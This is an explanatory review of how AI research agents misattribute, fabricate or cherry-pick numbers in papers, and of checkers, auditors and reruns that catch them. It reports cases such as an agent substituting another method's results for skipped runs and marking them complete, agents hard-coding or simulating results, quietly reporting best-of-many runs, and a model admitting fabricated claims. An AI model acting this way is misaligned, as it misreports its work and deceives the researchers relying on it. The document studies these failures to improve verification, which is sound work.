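Some of these matches may be coincidences. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still occurred somewhere in the files. Most invented numbers would therefore have a match too, and so would most correct numbers that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. For instance, an agent is unlikely to have copied its overhead from a timer. The baseline's fidelity is a more convincing case, because it is the same kind of measurement in the same kind of experiment. The study is good evidence that agents misattribute numbers, but the 81% may well be too high.

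A quarter of the results in this sample were unsupported, while Nguyen and Bagci found a 4% error rate in agents' drafts. The two figures measure different things because Nguyen and Bagci recalculated each number from the raw data, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for a saved result. Their method could therefore count a correctly calculated difference between two saved values as unsupported.

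### Misattribution through a macro

Many of these agents inserted their results with LaTeX macros instead of typing them. Claude Opus 5's paper on one quantum-computing problem had a file of 582 macros.

The study doesn't show whether macros help. Its software replaced every macro with its value before extracting the numbers, and none of the results separate inserted numbers from typed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from results files "would remove most of the misattribution we observed", but they didn't test this.

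One of the sessions that Lee and colleagues published shows how a macro can carry a value from the wrong run. Claude Opus 4.8 was adapting a simulation method to quantum chips on which only neighbouring qubits can interact, and it had to test its adapted method on four problems and two chip layouts. For the two problems that needed the most computation, it skipped the runs on one layout. It then edited the script that generated the paper's numbers to use a different method's result wherever a run was missing.

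The agent argued that the missing runs would only repeat existing results, because on the other two problems its method had needed exactly the same operations as the standard one on that layout. It also recorded the substitution in a log. The numbers may well be right, but the paper reported them for runs that never took place. The agent's final check tested only the four combinations on the other layout but marked all eight as complete.

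A rule against typed digits would not have caught this error, because every number came from a file. To catch it, the build would have to track which run each value belonged to and reject its use for any other run.

An agent can also credit a real result to the wrong design. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes a run in which an agent proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it. The replacement's score is real, but it doesn't measure how the addition would have performed.

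### Looking up the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether searching the agent's files for each number in a paper would catch unsupported numbers. The search missed 87% of them in one set of papers and 95% in another.

The search can't catch a misattributed number, because that number is in the files. The value 0.1000 in the table above occurred 24 times in the agent's output, and the occurrence that best matched the sentence was a setting. In the running example, a search would find 83.0 if any script had saved it, and would find the baseline's 75.1 even if the sentence gave it as the classifier's accuracy. The registries described earlier reduce the problem by searching only under one condition, but the number may still belong to a related quantity stored under that condition.

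### Comparing the words

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a reported number with the words attached to each saved value that could be its source. The checker collects the meaningful words from the surrounding 160 characters if the number is in a sentence, and uses the row label, column heading and caption if it is in a table. The words for a saved value come from its name or log line and its file path.

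It ignores large blocks of raw data and scores every remaining saved value that rounds to the number in the paper. If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* is the set of words around the saved value, the score is:

```
score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)
```

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score when either set is long, because a long set shares words with many others by chance. Only the highest score for each number is kept, and it must be at least 0.12.

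The sentence "The classifier reached 81.6% accuracy, against 75.1% for the baseline, a gain of 6.4 points" has about six meaningful words: classifier, reached, accuracy, baseline, gain and points. The saved value 81.5556 is named eval.classifier, which is two words. The two sets share one word and contain seven different words in total, so the score is 1 / (√7 · √6), or 0.15, which is high enough.

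The checker next runs a decoy test to estimate whether a wrong number would have scored just as well. It shifts the number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place. For 81.6, this gives ten decoys from 80.6 to 82.6. It scores each decoy in the same sentence and certifies the original number only if no decoy scores as high. None of the ten decoys matches a value in the example's log, so the checker certifies 81.6.

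By the same arithmetic, the checker would miss a swap of the two accuracies. The words around each number would stay the same, so both would still score 0.15. If the log also had a value called eval.classifier.readable, the 83.0% would score 0.14 and pass as well. The checker is better at detecting a number from a different part of the project than at distinguishing two results in the same sentence.

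In practice, it certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had found support for 78 of those (92%). The researchers had fixed its settings before anyone labelled a number, and two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled.

The word score alone certified 103 results, of which 95 (also 92%) had support. Adding the decoy test didn't improve that percentage, and it removed 17 correct certifications. But it cut the share of deliberately altered values that the checker certified from 19% to 1.3%, so it is useful against an agent that invents numbers.

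The checker's main weakness is its low coverage. After weighting, it certified only 23% of the results. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were still supported (57% in one set of papers and 72% in the other), so a missing certification doesn't mean a number is wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 supported numbers that the checker had missed. In 18 cases another saved value scored higher, often because it was in a log line or had a generic name. In 13 cases the score was too low, typically because the sentence had several numbers and therefore many unrelated words. In the other 6, the decoys matched other results in a dense table.

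Nguyen and Bagci had even less success with a decoy test on ten large code repositories. Only 7% of the real numbers passed, compared with 1% of the altered ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran their checker on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are. But part of the gap probably comes from the checker. It normally recognizes only about a third of the numbers that have support, and at that rate it couldn't certify 76% of any agent's numbers.

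Unusually, Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Sol with the benchmark's judge, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge uses only two or three questions per paper to assess whether numbers are traceable, so it may be checking the headline results and missing problems elsewhere.

### Asking a language model

A language model can judge the meaning of a sentence, which a count of shared words can't. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 what the annotators had seen: the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three saved values that matched best. This table covers the 129 results that they hadn't used to tune any method, 94 of which had support:

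| Method | Results accepted | Accepted results with support | Share of supported results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Word score and decoy test | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Both of the last two agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The model accepted nearly all the supported numbers, and 89% of the numbers it accepted had support, the same share as for the checker. But it more often accepted a real value taken from the wrong place. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, the model accepted 19, all misattributions, while the checker accepted 7.

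Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify the numbers it can, then using a model to sort the rest for a person to review. This seems sensible because when the model accepted a number that the checker hadn't certified, it was right about 80% of the time. The model also relied on the checker to find the three candidates, so it couldn't fully replace the checker.

### Recomputing the number

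PaperAnchor doesn't need to search for a number's source, because the agent states in its recipe how it got the number. On the 300 numbers from agents' drafts, PaperAnchor caught far more errors than a search for saved values did, even though that search also used nearby words. Nguyen and Bagci also tested audit agents on the same sample. Each agent read the finished paper and tried to recalculate its numbers without using the recipes.

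| Checker | Errors caught, of 13 that two models agreed on | Correct numbers flagged, of 193 | Errors caught, of 16 that people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a saved value | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Recipe check | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5 audit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Opus 5.5 audit | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Recipe check or Opus audit | 13 | 36 | 16 |

For the Opus row, Opus gave each number a probability of being wrong, and Nguyen and Bagci chose the cutoff after seeing the results, so that Opus would flag no more correct numbers than the recipe check did. They also used Sonnet and Opus to produce the labels for the first two columns, which favors those models. The last column relies on people and is a fairer test.

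The recipe check missed two errors, both involving a number for a quantity close to the one described: the count of 14 series that included two variants, and the 19.6% with a different total. The Opus audit caught both but missed some rounding errors, including −3.05 printed as −3.0, which it gave only a 5% chance of being wrong.

In eight of the recipe check's false alarms, the typed number was correct but the recipe calculated the wrong quantity. Generate mode has no typed number to compare with the recipe's result, so the same eight recipes would have put wrong numbers into the papers without a warning.

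A disagreement between a typed number and a recipe for the same quantity can reveal a mistake in either one. Generate mode removes typing and rounding errors, but it also removes this comparison. The eight cases may overstate the problem, since the agents wrote these recipes after finishing the drafts and might have done better while writing the sentences.

### Checking what a number means

One remedy is to attach a structured label to each saved value, with separate fields for the details that agents tend to mix up. In the running example, the log could look like this:

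```
value     metric     model        items   blanks
81.5556   accuracy   classifier   450     count as wrong
83.0317   accuracy   classifier   442     dropped
75.1111   accuracy   baseline     450     count as wrong
```

The build could then block the subtraction of 75.1 from 83.0, because the two percentages cover different numbers of items. It could also print the counts automatically, as in "83.0% (367 of 442)", so that a reader who expects 450 items can see that there are only 442. Solatorio's claims for official statistics already have such fields, including country, date and unit.

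Labels can distinguish two results only by differences that were recorded. If the log had no column for blanks and no item count, the two accuracies would look like the same measurement. The script that runs the experiment should also write the label, and the label should stay with the value. Otherwise, an agent could give one run's result another run's label, much as Claude Opus 4.8 did with its macros. None of these studies measured whether labels reduce misattribution, but the checker's trouble with generic names suggests that descriptive names would at least make misattribution easier to find.

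Each PaperAnchor recipe has a looser kind of label, a line stating what the number means. Nguyen and Bagci propose comparing this line with the sentence in the paper, but they haven't tested this. The comparison would help catch a number described as "accuracy on readable answers" in the recipe but "accuracy on all 450 items" in the paper.

Comparing the statement with the sentence would not help if the statement were wrong too. The statement in the recipe at the start of this section is only "accuracy (%) of the classifier", which agrees with the sentence. The agent could even have written "on all test items" and still dropped the blanks in the code. A useful comparison would therefore have to include the code. Even that might not catch the error in the count of 14 series, because code that counts 14 entries looks right until someone opens the data and notices that two are variants.

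A second auditor can do that. This remedy has the best evidence so far, since the recipe check and the Opus audit together caught all 16 errors. The auditor should work out the number from the sentence and the data before seeing the recipe. In an earlier audit by Nguyen and Bagci, the auditing model read the recipes and reported 40 errors. A new audit without the recipes disagreed about 17 of them. In about 10 of those 17 cases, the first auditor had followed a recipe that used the wrong baseline, total or group.

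An auditor can also measure a similar but different quantity, as in the earlier trial where one counted a different set of models. When the auditor gets 81.6% and the recipe gives 83.0%, both calculations are correct, and someone has to decide which result the paper should report. It may be enough to reword the sentence as "The classifier was right on 83.0% of the 442 answers that could be read", which is true, but the baseline then needs to be scored on the same 442 items before anyone reports a gain.

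## What if the code, the data or the sentence is wrong?

Suppose every reference in the running example is correct and the classifier got 367 of the 450 test items right. But a bug in the training script put 90 of the test items, along with their answers, in the training data. A classifier usually does better on items it has seen, so the 81.6% accuracy overstates how well it would do on new ones. The number would still pass every check that compares the report with saved results, because it matches them.

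### Faulty analysis code

Before Ifargan and colleagues added the links between numbers and code, they vetted papers that data-to-paper had written without human help. The first ten used two public datasets, a US health survey and a record of Twitter interactions between members of Congress, and the system chose its own research questions. In all ten, the tables reported the analysis results correctly, but two papers were seriously wrong. One misinterpreted a correct analysis and drew conclusions beyond its scope. The other had a faulty analysis, so its statements about social interactions and party affiliation had no basis.

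Ifargan and colleagues then gave the system the goals and data of two published studies, and ran it ten times on each. For the first study, on a policy change in a neonatal intensive care unit, all ten papers reproduced the analysis, though two misinterpreted the results. The second study compared ways of predicting how deep to insert a breathing tube in a child. With the original goal, which required many predictive models, 90% of the papers had errors. With a nearly identical goal that required fewer models, 10 to 20% did. Two or three one-sentence comments from a person, usually on the code, were enough to make the papers accurate even on the harder goals.

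Links from the numbers to the code wouldn't have prevented these errors. The system used ChatGPT models whose training data ended in 2021, so current models would probably make fewer of them.

Another model could read the code instead. Dong (2026) tested this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, using programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for SciCode, a set of research programming problems with numerical tests by scientists. A GPT-5.6 model read each program without seeing the tests. In a single reading, it flagged 62% of the 81 faulty programs and 20% of the 150 correct ones. Over eight readings, it flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones at least once.

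Those false alarms matter more when most code is correct. If one program in ten were faulty, a single reading of 100 programs would flag about 6 faulty ones and 18 correct ones. (SciCode's own tests contain mistakes, so some of the "faulty" programs may be fine.)

### Invented results

Sometimes the code doesn't run the experiment at all. *MLR-Bench* (2025) found that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. Agents have improved since then, but the problem remains.

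Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, used Claude Code to compare 144 AI-written papers with their code. The papers came from three automated research systems and from a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. Claude Code extracted 6,978 claims, which were numerical results and figure labels, then read the code behind each one and ran it where necessary. It verified 50% of the claims and couldn't settle 29%. It classed the other 21% as fabrications, which here means any mismatch between the paper and what the code does or outputs, whether or not it was deliberate:

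| Where the mismatch was | Claims | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | 99 | Mock data instead of the real dataset (65%) |
| Experiment | 1,174 | Simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment (45%) |
| Reported result | 206 | A value that conflicts with the saved logs (86%) |

Report-by-reference mainly prevents the last kind of error, which makes up only 14% of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a claim with several problems was counted only under the first row that applied.

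A build step would have printed most of the others without an error. One conference paper reported that 85.5% of attempts, plus or minus 4.5, reached the goal, but its script drew random numbers around a fixed rate of 0.85. A script like that can leave a log and a results file, and a recipe that averaged the file would follow all of PaperAnchor's rules.

The rate was 54% of claims for MLR-Agent, the system built for *MLR-Bench*, and 0.4% for FARS, the newest of the three systems. At least one fabrication appeared in 59% of the accepted conference papers. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 14% of the fabrications that Claude Code found.

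People checked 144 of Claude Code's fabrication flags and agreed with 142. But nobody searched the papers for fabrications it had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

### When the log, the results and the report agree

Dong also tested what happens when someone writes the same wrong value everywhere. He took 74 correct SciCode programs and packaged each one with its input, a run log, a results file and a report that cited the log for each number. He then made a faulty copy of every package. In 49 copies, the files disagreed, for example because the report gave a different number from the log. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all had the same wrong value, either 1,000 times too large or off by 5%.

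A consistency check compared each number in a report with its cited source. It flagged all 49 packages in which a number disagreed with its source, but none of the 25 fabrications in which the numbers and sources agreed.

The GPT-5.6 auditor flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them. It usually worked out the answer from the code. For example, it calculated 1 for a quantity that the report gave as 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, but in 8 of those it had found a mistake that Dong made while building them. The programs were small enough to work through by hand, so the auditor would probably do much worse on an analysis that takes hours to run.

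Re-execution means running the saved code again to see whether it gives the reported value. It can expose a consistent fabrication without relying on a model's judgment, because the program still produces the right answer. In Dong's test it missed four faults, all in results close to zero. The comparison used the default margin in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, which treats *a* and *b* as equal when:

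```
|a − b| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 · |b|
```

With this rule, a result of one trillionth could become a thousand times larger and still pass, because the difference is below the fixed part of the margin. A margin that depended only on the size of the result would have caught the four faults, but it would also raise false alarms when the true answer is zero and the output is rounding noise.

The test's false values were in the log, so report-by-reference would prevent this if the agent couldn't edit the log. All 74 programs were correct, which is the best case for re-execution. By contrast, re-running the script that drew its success rate from around 0.85 would give roughly the same rate every time.

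### Simulated and damaged data

An agent can also run a real analysis on data it made up. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent, GLM-5.2, studied whether students' plans for an ideal city reveal misconceptions about urban geography. It reported that they do, with an AUC of about 0.71. (The AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the data came from a simulation in which the agent had set the strength of the link between plans and misconceptions by hand. The agent admitted in its review that the model could therefore "always 'win'", but its headline result still used the AUC as evidence about real classrooms.

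Simulating data is fine if the report says so. A program could trace each result back through the file records in K-Dense BYOK's log and flag any that depends only on files the agent created. PaperAnchor's rule that data must exist before the writing session is a weaker check, because an agent could have made the mock data in an earlier session.

Real data can be damaged too. Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of scientific measurements and left another 140 clean. A program with rules based on the data's documentation found 92 of the faulty tables and flagged no clean ones. The GPT-5.6 auditor found 65 and flagged 4 clean ones. Together they found 112 of the faulty tables.

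The auditor was useful when finding the fault required some understanding of the data. In one table, it argued that atoms whose radii span 135 picometres can't have an average radius of 1.6, and the value turned out to be in ångströms. But it found none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows, though a line of code could have detected the duplicates.

### Tools used where they aren't valid

A correct formula can give a misleading answer if the data doesn't meet its assumptions. The 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy, 78.0% to 85.1%, comes from a formula that treats the 450 items as independent. Suppose that they are really paragraphs from 45 documents, ten from each, and that the classifier tends to do well or badly on a whole document. With *m* items per document and a correlation of *ρ* between results from the same document, the interval should be wider by a factor of:

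```
√(1 + (m − 1) · ρ)
```

If the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 1.67, and the interval becomes 75.6% to 87.6%. The lower end is barely above the baseline's 75.1%. The recipe for the narrower interval would still run, read the right file and pass the checks.

Something similar can happen with the program that scores an experiment. Meng and colleagues audited papers by five research systems. One task the systems were given was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. In a paper by one of them, AI-Researcher, the code raised its score by moving values into different columns, which destroyed the table's meaning. The scoring program didn't test for this, so the score was worthless even though the program had really produced it.

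Generated code for physics simulations can also run without errors and still solve the wrong equations. Dong cites research on this problem by Song and colleagues (2026).

Software can check some of these conditions. Data-to-paper, for instance, has built-in guards against common mistakes with particular statistics packages. A function that calculates intervals could require the agent to state how the items are grouped. But somebody has to anticipate each mistake, and the agent could still give the wrong grouping.

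### Selective reporting

An agent can run an experiment many times and report only the best result. Owen (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, found this in InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can invent better ways to train AI models. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their session records show that they knew what they were doing. The task didn't allow this selection, and without it little of the claimed improvement remained.

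If the results of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 will be 1.9 above, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 above. If the classifier's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and the agent reported the best of 20 runs but ran the baseline only once, about 1.9 points of the 6.4-point gain would be luck.

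Meng and colleagues found a related problem in papers by AI Scientist-v2, a research system from Sakana AI. When they reran the submitted code for 12 of its papers, the score matched the reported one in only 5. In 4 of the other 7, the writing model had taken the score from a different version of the experiment. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted code had scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but in one of the four cases the reported score was worse than the submitted code's, so some of it may be misattribution.

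An evidence store can help prevent selective reporting if it keeps every run. The build step could then print the number of runs next to each result, as in "81.6% (best of 20 runs)", or the recipe could average all the runs. Another standard practice is to choose the best run on one set of items and report its accuracy on another. None of this helps if the agent can delete runs or do runs that aren't logged.

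### Methods that the code didn't use

Number checks usually don't cover the methods section. Ma and colleagues found that the main results in SAGE's papers could generally be traced to real measurements, but that some papers named datasets, software or statistical tests that the code had never used. One paper named Friedman-1, an artificial dataset, when the experiment had used California Housing, a real one.

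AI Scientist-v2 made similar mistakes. One of its papers described a simulation with MadGraph and Pythia, two standard programs in particle physics, but the code had fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself.

Meng and colleagues measured how common this is in their audit of 75 papers, 15 from each system. A language model compared each paper's methods section with the submitted code several times, and the majority verdict counted. It ignored omitted details and objected only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm. The last column shows how many papers' scores matched when Meng and colleagues reran the code, leaving out one task whose score depends on the hardware:

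| System | Method matches code (of 15) | Score matches on rerun (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 14 | 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 12 | 9 |
| DeepScientist | 5 | 11 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 | 5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 | 5 |

Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were right, but two thirds of its papers described the wrong method. AutoResearchClaw, which checks its numbers against a registry, had the worst methods sections. Meng and colleagues explain that AutoResearchClaw's writing agent never saw the logic of the final code and made up names and descriptions for the algorithms.

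These results favor ScientistOne, and the team that built it also designed the audit. People checked only a sample of the verdicts on methods. AI Scientist-v2 was at a disadvantage because its makers designed it for a different kind of task.

In ScientistOne's one failure, the paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. The mismatch got past a verifier that is supposed to check descriptions of methods as well as numbers.

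The simplest remedy is to let the writing agent read the final code. References could also supply some of the facts in a methods section. If the script logged the name of the dataset it loaded, the agent could write {run.dataset} and the build would print "California Housing". This would work for names, sample sizes and settings, but not for a description of how an algorithm works.

### Conclusions that go beyond the numbers

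Interpretation is harder to trace than calculation. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that cites a source for every statement in its reports, either a published paper or a notebook with the code. Scientists judged 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the cited sources, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves.

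They found that 79.4% of the statements were accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last figure is imprecise because it works out at 11 of 19 statements, but the gap is large.

One of Kosmos's own studies shows how this can happen. Kosmos analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, and its estimates for the main chemicals were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos and the scientists both concluded that the cooled brain recycles nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brain was making more of them from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this, because it included the amount of each chemical but not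 how quickly the brain was making it.

A sentence can also contradict a correct number. One DeepScientist paper said higher was better for a score that measured cost, which made the worst result look like the best. Another paper in the audit by Meng and colleagues claimed "sub-millisecond latency", but its own table gave 7.9 milliseconds.

A condition in the build, like those in Dietrich's dataref package, could have caught the second error by testing whether the delay was below one millisecond. No such test exists for "near-optimal", one of the phrases that ScientistOne's verifier failed to flag.

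### Repeating the analysis with the results hidden

Rerunning the code repeats any bug in it. An independent reimplementation might not, because another agent writes new code from the description of the methods. That agent shouldn't see the reported numbers, because in early trials for *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents often copied the numbers when they could see them.

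In the final version, one model extracts the methods from a paper and blanks every number in its tables. An agent then gets the methods, the empty tables and the original data, and writes code to fill in the tables. A program compares the new numbers with the published ones.

Kohler and colleagues tried this on 48 papers in economics and political science whose published results other researchers had already reproduced by rerunning the original code. They mainly measured how well the agents reproduced regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another. The best combination of model and agent software got the same sign (positive or negative) as the published value for 91% of the coefficients it produced. More than 80% were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, roughly the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The weakest combination got the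 sign right for 75%, not much better than the 68% it would have got by always guessing "positive".

The code for these papers was known to give the published numbers, so even the best agent would raise a false alarm for nearly one coefficient in five. A model that investigated the differences attributed the largest share to gaps in the papers, but people who checked a sample of 49 explanations agreed with only 33. In one case, the paper didn't say which number stood for Democrats in the data, and an agent guessed 100 instead of 200.

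Agents' results also varied from run to run. When Kohler and colleagues repeated some runs, an agent's two estimates of the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 standard errors in 25 to 32% of comparisons. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an error. A match is more reassuring, because two agents are unlikely to arrive at the same number by different mistakes. Checking results this way is also expensive, and the best combination cost the most.

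Kohler and colleagues tested the method on papers by people, but it seems well suited to reports by agents too. It tests the methods section along with the code, so a paper that named Friedman-1 when its results came from California Housing would probably fail. It would also often expose a lucky run, since a new run is likely to be closer to average. If the description has gaps, the writing agent can be told to fill them. But the second agent uses the same data, so it would reproduce a result based on mock data. It would also use the wrong formula if the report called for it.

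### False confidence

A report with traceable numbers looks more trustworthy, and readers may extend that trust to claims that nobody has checked. There is little direct evidence on this. The closest is the small study of SymGen, in which links to the data made people slightly more confident in their judgments but no better at finding errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite older research on automation, which found that people rely too heavily on systems that appear competent. Dong warns that a provenance check verifies only that the files agree and doesn't guarantee that a result is right.

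Developers' descriptions of their systems can add to the problem. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) introduces the approach behind ScientistOne as "designed to eliminate hallucinations", although the audit had found the paper with the invented solver.

Accurate numbers are also weak evidence that the text around them is true. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which the model Fable 5 was helping to prepare that paper. The model presented accurate tables from the results files and, in the same confident tone, made three false claims about how the study worked. The author noticed only because the model's account was inconsistent. When challenged, the model said that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the claims.

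More precise labels for the checks in reports would help. In a system like PCN, the invented success rate of 85.5% could appear marked "verified". A label such as "matches results file" would be just as easy to print, and readers would be less likely to mistake it for approval of the experiment.

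## Will the notebook give the same number when someone else runs it?

"Reproducible" is another label that readers can misunderstand. Calling the running example's 81.6% reproducible might mean that saved code produced the number once, that the code still runs, or that it still gives 81.6%. A log can show the first, but somebody has to run the code again to check the other two. *OpenSAFELY*, which describes a platform for analyzing health records, warns that code can run again without errors and still give different results from the published ones.

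### A value that the visible code can't produce

In an ordinary notebook, the author can run the cells in any order, and the variables they create stay in memory. A displayed result may therefore depend on code that is no longer in the notebook, a problem known as hidden state. Here is a notebook for the version of the running example in which 8 of the classifier's 450 answers are blank:

```
In [1]:   rows = load("predictions.csv")

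In [3]:   right = sum(r["classifier"] == r["answer"] for r in rows)
          100 * right / len(rows)

Out[3]:   83.0317
```

Anyone who runs these two cells will get 81.5556. The author got 83.0317 because there used to be another cell between them, which dropped the blank answers:

```
In [2]:   rows = [r for r in rows if r["classifier"] != ""]
```

The author ran this cell and then deleted it. Deleting the cell didn't undo its effect, so the list still had only 442 items when the last cell ran. The only clue is that the cell numbers, which follow the order of execution, jump from 1 to 3.

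Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, describe two other ways to create hidden state. An author can run a cell twice, which matters if it adds 1 to a total, or edit a cell after running it. Editing doesn't even leave a gap in the numbering. Among the GitHub notebooks whose execution order was clear, 36% had cells out of order and 77% had at least one gap. (Many gaps are harmless, because the missing cell may have changed nothing.)

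Agents can create hidden state too. *I-PTC* (2026), which describes an agent that works in a notebook-style session, argues that this is less of a problem for agents because the log records every cell, output and error in order. That is true if the person rerunning the analysis has the log. If the agent shares only a tidied notebook, the reader has the same problem as in the example above. The log also needs to include cells that crashed, because in *I-PTC* the changes a cell makes before an error are kept.

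### Other reasons for a different number

Missing packages and files usually stop the code with an error, so the person running it knows something is wrong. Random numbers, web data and hardware can change a result without causing an error.

A program generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. But if an author sets the seed in the first cell and runs a later cell twice, the second run uses the next numbers in the sequence and may give a different result.

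In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 logged agent runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They reran the code from the logs, so no model had to write it again. With the declared settings restored, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the additional 26 had differed only in printed output, which is what a report would quote.

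Data from the web can change between runs, as with the arXiv total in the paper by Saraiva and colleagues.

Hardware matters because computers round during calculations, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which can slightly change how the result is rounded. This won't affect an accuracy computed from saved predictions. But if someone retrains the classifier, these tiny differences can build up over millions of steps until the classifier answers a few items differently.

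### The record for code written by people

The best-known figures come from Pimentel and colleagues, who tried to rerun notebooks from GitHub projects created between 2013 and 2018. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2022) did the same for notebooks linked to biomedical papers. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) ran R files deposited in the Harvard Dataverse, first unchanged and then after automatic fixes for common problems such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer.

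| Code | Attempts counted | Ran to the end | Gave the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub notebooks (Pimentel and colleagues) | 863,878 | 24% | 4% |
| Biomedical notebooks (Samuel and Mietchen) | 2,684 | 15% | 9% |
| R files, unchanged (Trisovic and colleagues) | 3,830 | 25% | Not tested |
| R files, after fixes (Trisovic and colleagues) | 3,695 | 40% | Not tested |

The 4% probably understates how often research notebooks give the same results. More than a fifth of the GitHub notebooks contained words such as "homework" or "lesson", so many were never meant for publication. The comparison also counted trivial differences, such as dates and memory addresses, as mismatches. When the team later ignored these, up to 15% of notebooks matched, although the most lenient version of that test also ignored every difference between images.

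The biomedical figures cover only notebooks whose listed packages could still be installed. The R figures leave out the files that hit a time limit, about half of the total. Trisovic and colleagues also report that 56% of files ran either with or without the fixes, but that figure leaves out two thirds of the files.

Newer results are not much better. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) reran 12,106 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, with current software, and 26% reproduced their scores. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues, 2026) tried to rerun 19 notebooks from papers published in *Nature* in 2024, with up to an hour spent fixing each one. Only two fully reproduced. Eleven failed because data files were missing and four because of package problems. The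 other two might have worked with more time.

### Code written by agents

Agents do better in tests of whether new code runs on a clean computer. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents write 300 small projects, then installed only the packages the agents had listed. Overall, 68% of the projects ran on the first attempt, and the rate for Python projects was 89%.

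In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) repeated the test with 50 new tasks in each of four languages. In Python, the first version ran for 88% of tasks with Codex, 86% with Claude Code and 32% with Gemini Code Assist. After the agents received the error messages and had up to ten attempts at repairs, every Python project ran. A single test in a clean environment, with errors sent back to the agent, would therefore be worth including in a system that writes reports.

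These percentages are not directly comparable with the 24% for GitHub notebooks. The agents' projects were small programs that needed no outside services, and the researchers ran them while the packages were still current. The agents also had instructions to list an exact version of every package.

Research code is harder. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) tested 57 medical research projects. Code written directly by GPT-5 completed its first run in 60 to 75% of cases, depending on the type of task, compared with 86 to 93% for the paper's own system. Neither figure measures whether a second run would give the same number.

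The closest test so far is an audit by Meng and colleagues, who reran the code behind agent-written papers and often got a different score. No one seems to have done a comparable test of agent-written notebooks yet.

### Getting a rerun to work

The simplest precaution is to restart the notebook, which clears its memory, and run every cell from top to bottom. In the example above, the displayed 83.0317 would change to 81.5556. But on the author's computer, the notebook can still use a file or package that nobody else has. Running it from a fresh copy of the project on a clean system, as in the tests by Vangala and Malik, is a better test.

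Some notebooks prevent hidden state as the author works. *Plainbook* explains that marimo, a Python notebook, determines which cells use which variables. When a cell changes, marimo can identify which others need to run again, and when someone deletes a cell, marimo deletes that cell's variables too. Each PaperAnchor recipe loads its own data, which is a simpler way to avoid most of the problem.

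*FlowBook* (2026) describes a tool that flags notebook cells whose results might change in a rerun. In its tests, 38% of the flagged cells produced no visible change when they ran again, usually because they changed only something in memory or wrote the same values as before. An agent that had to fix every warning would do a lot of work that didn't change the report. The tests used one fixed set of software, so they don't show what happens after an upgrade.

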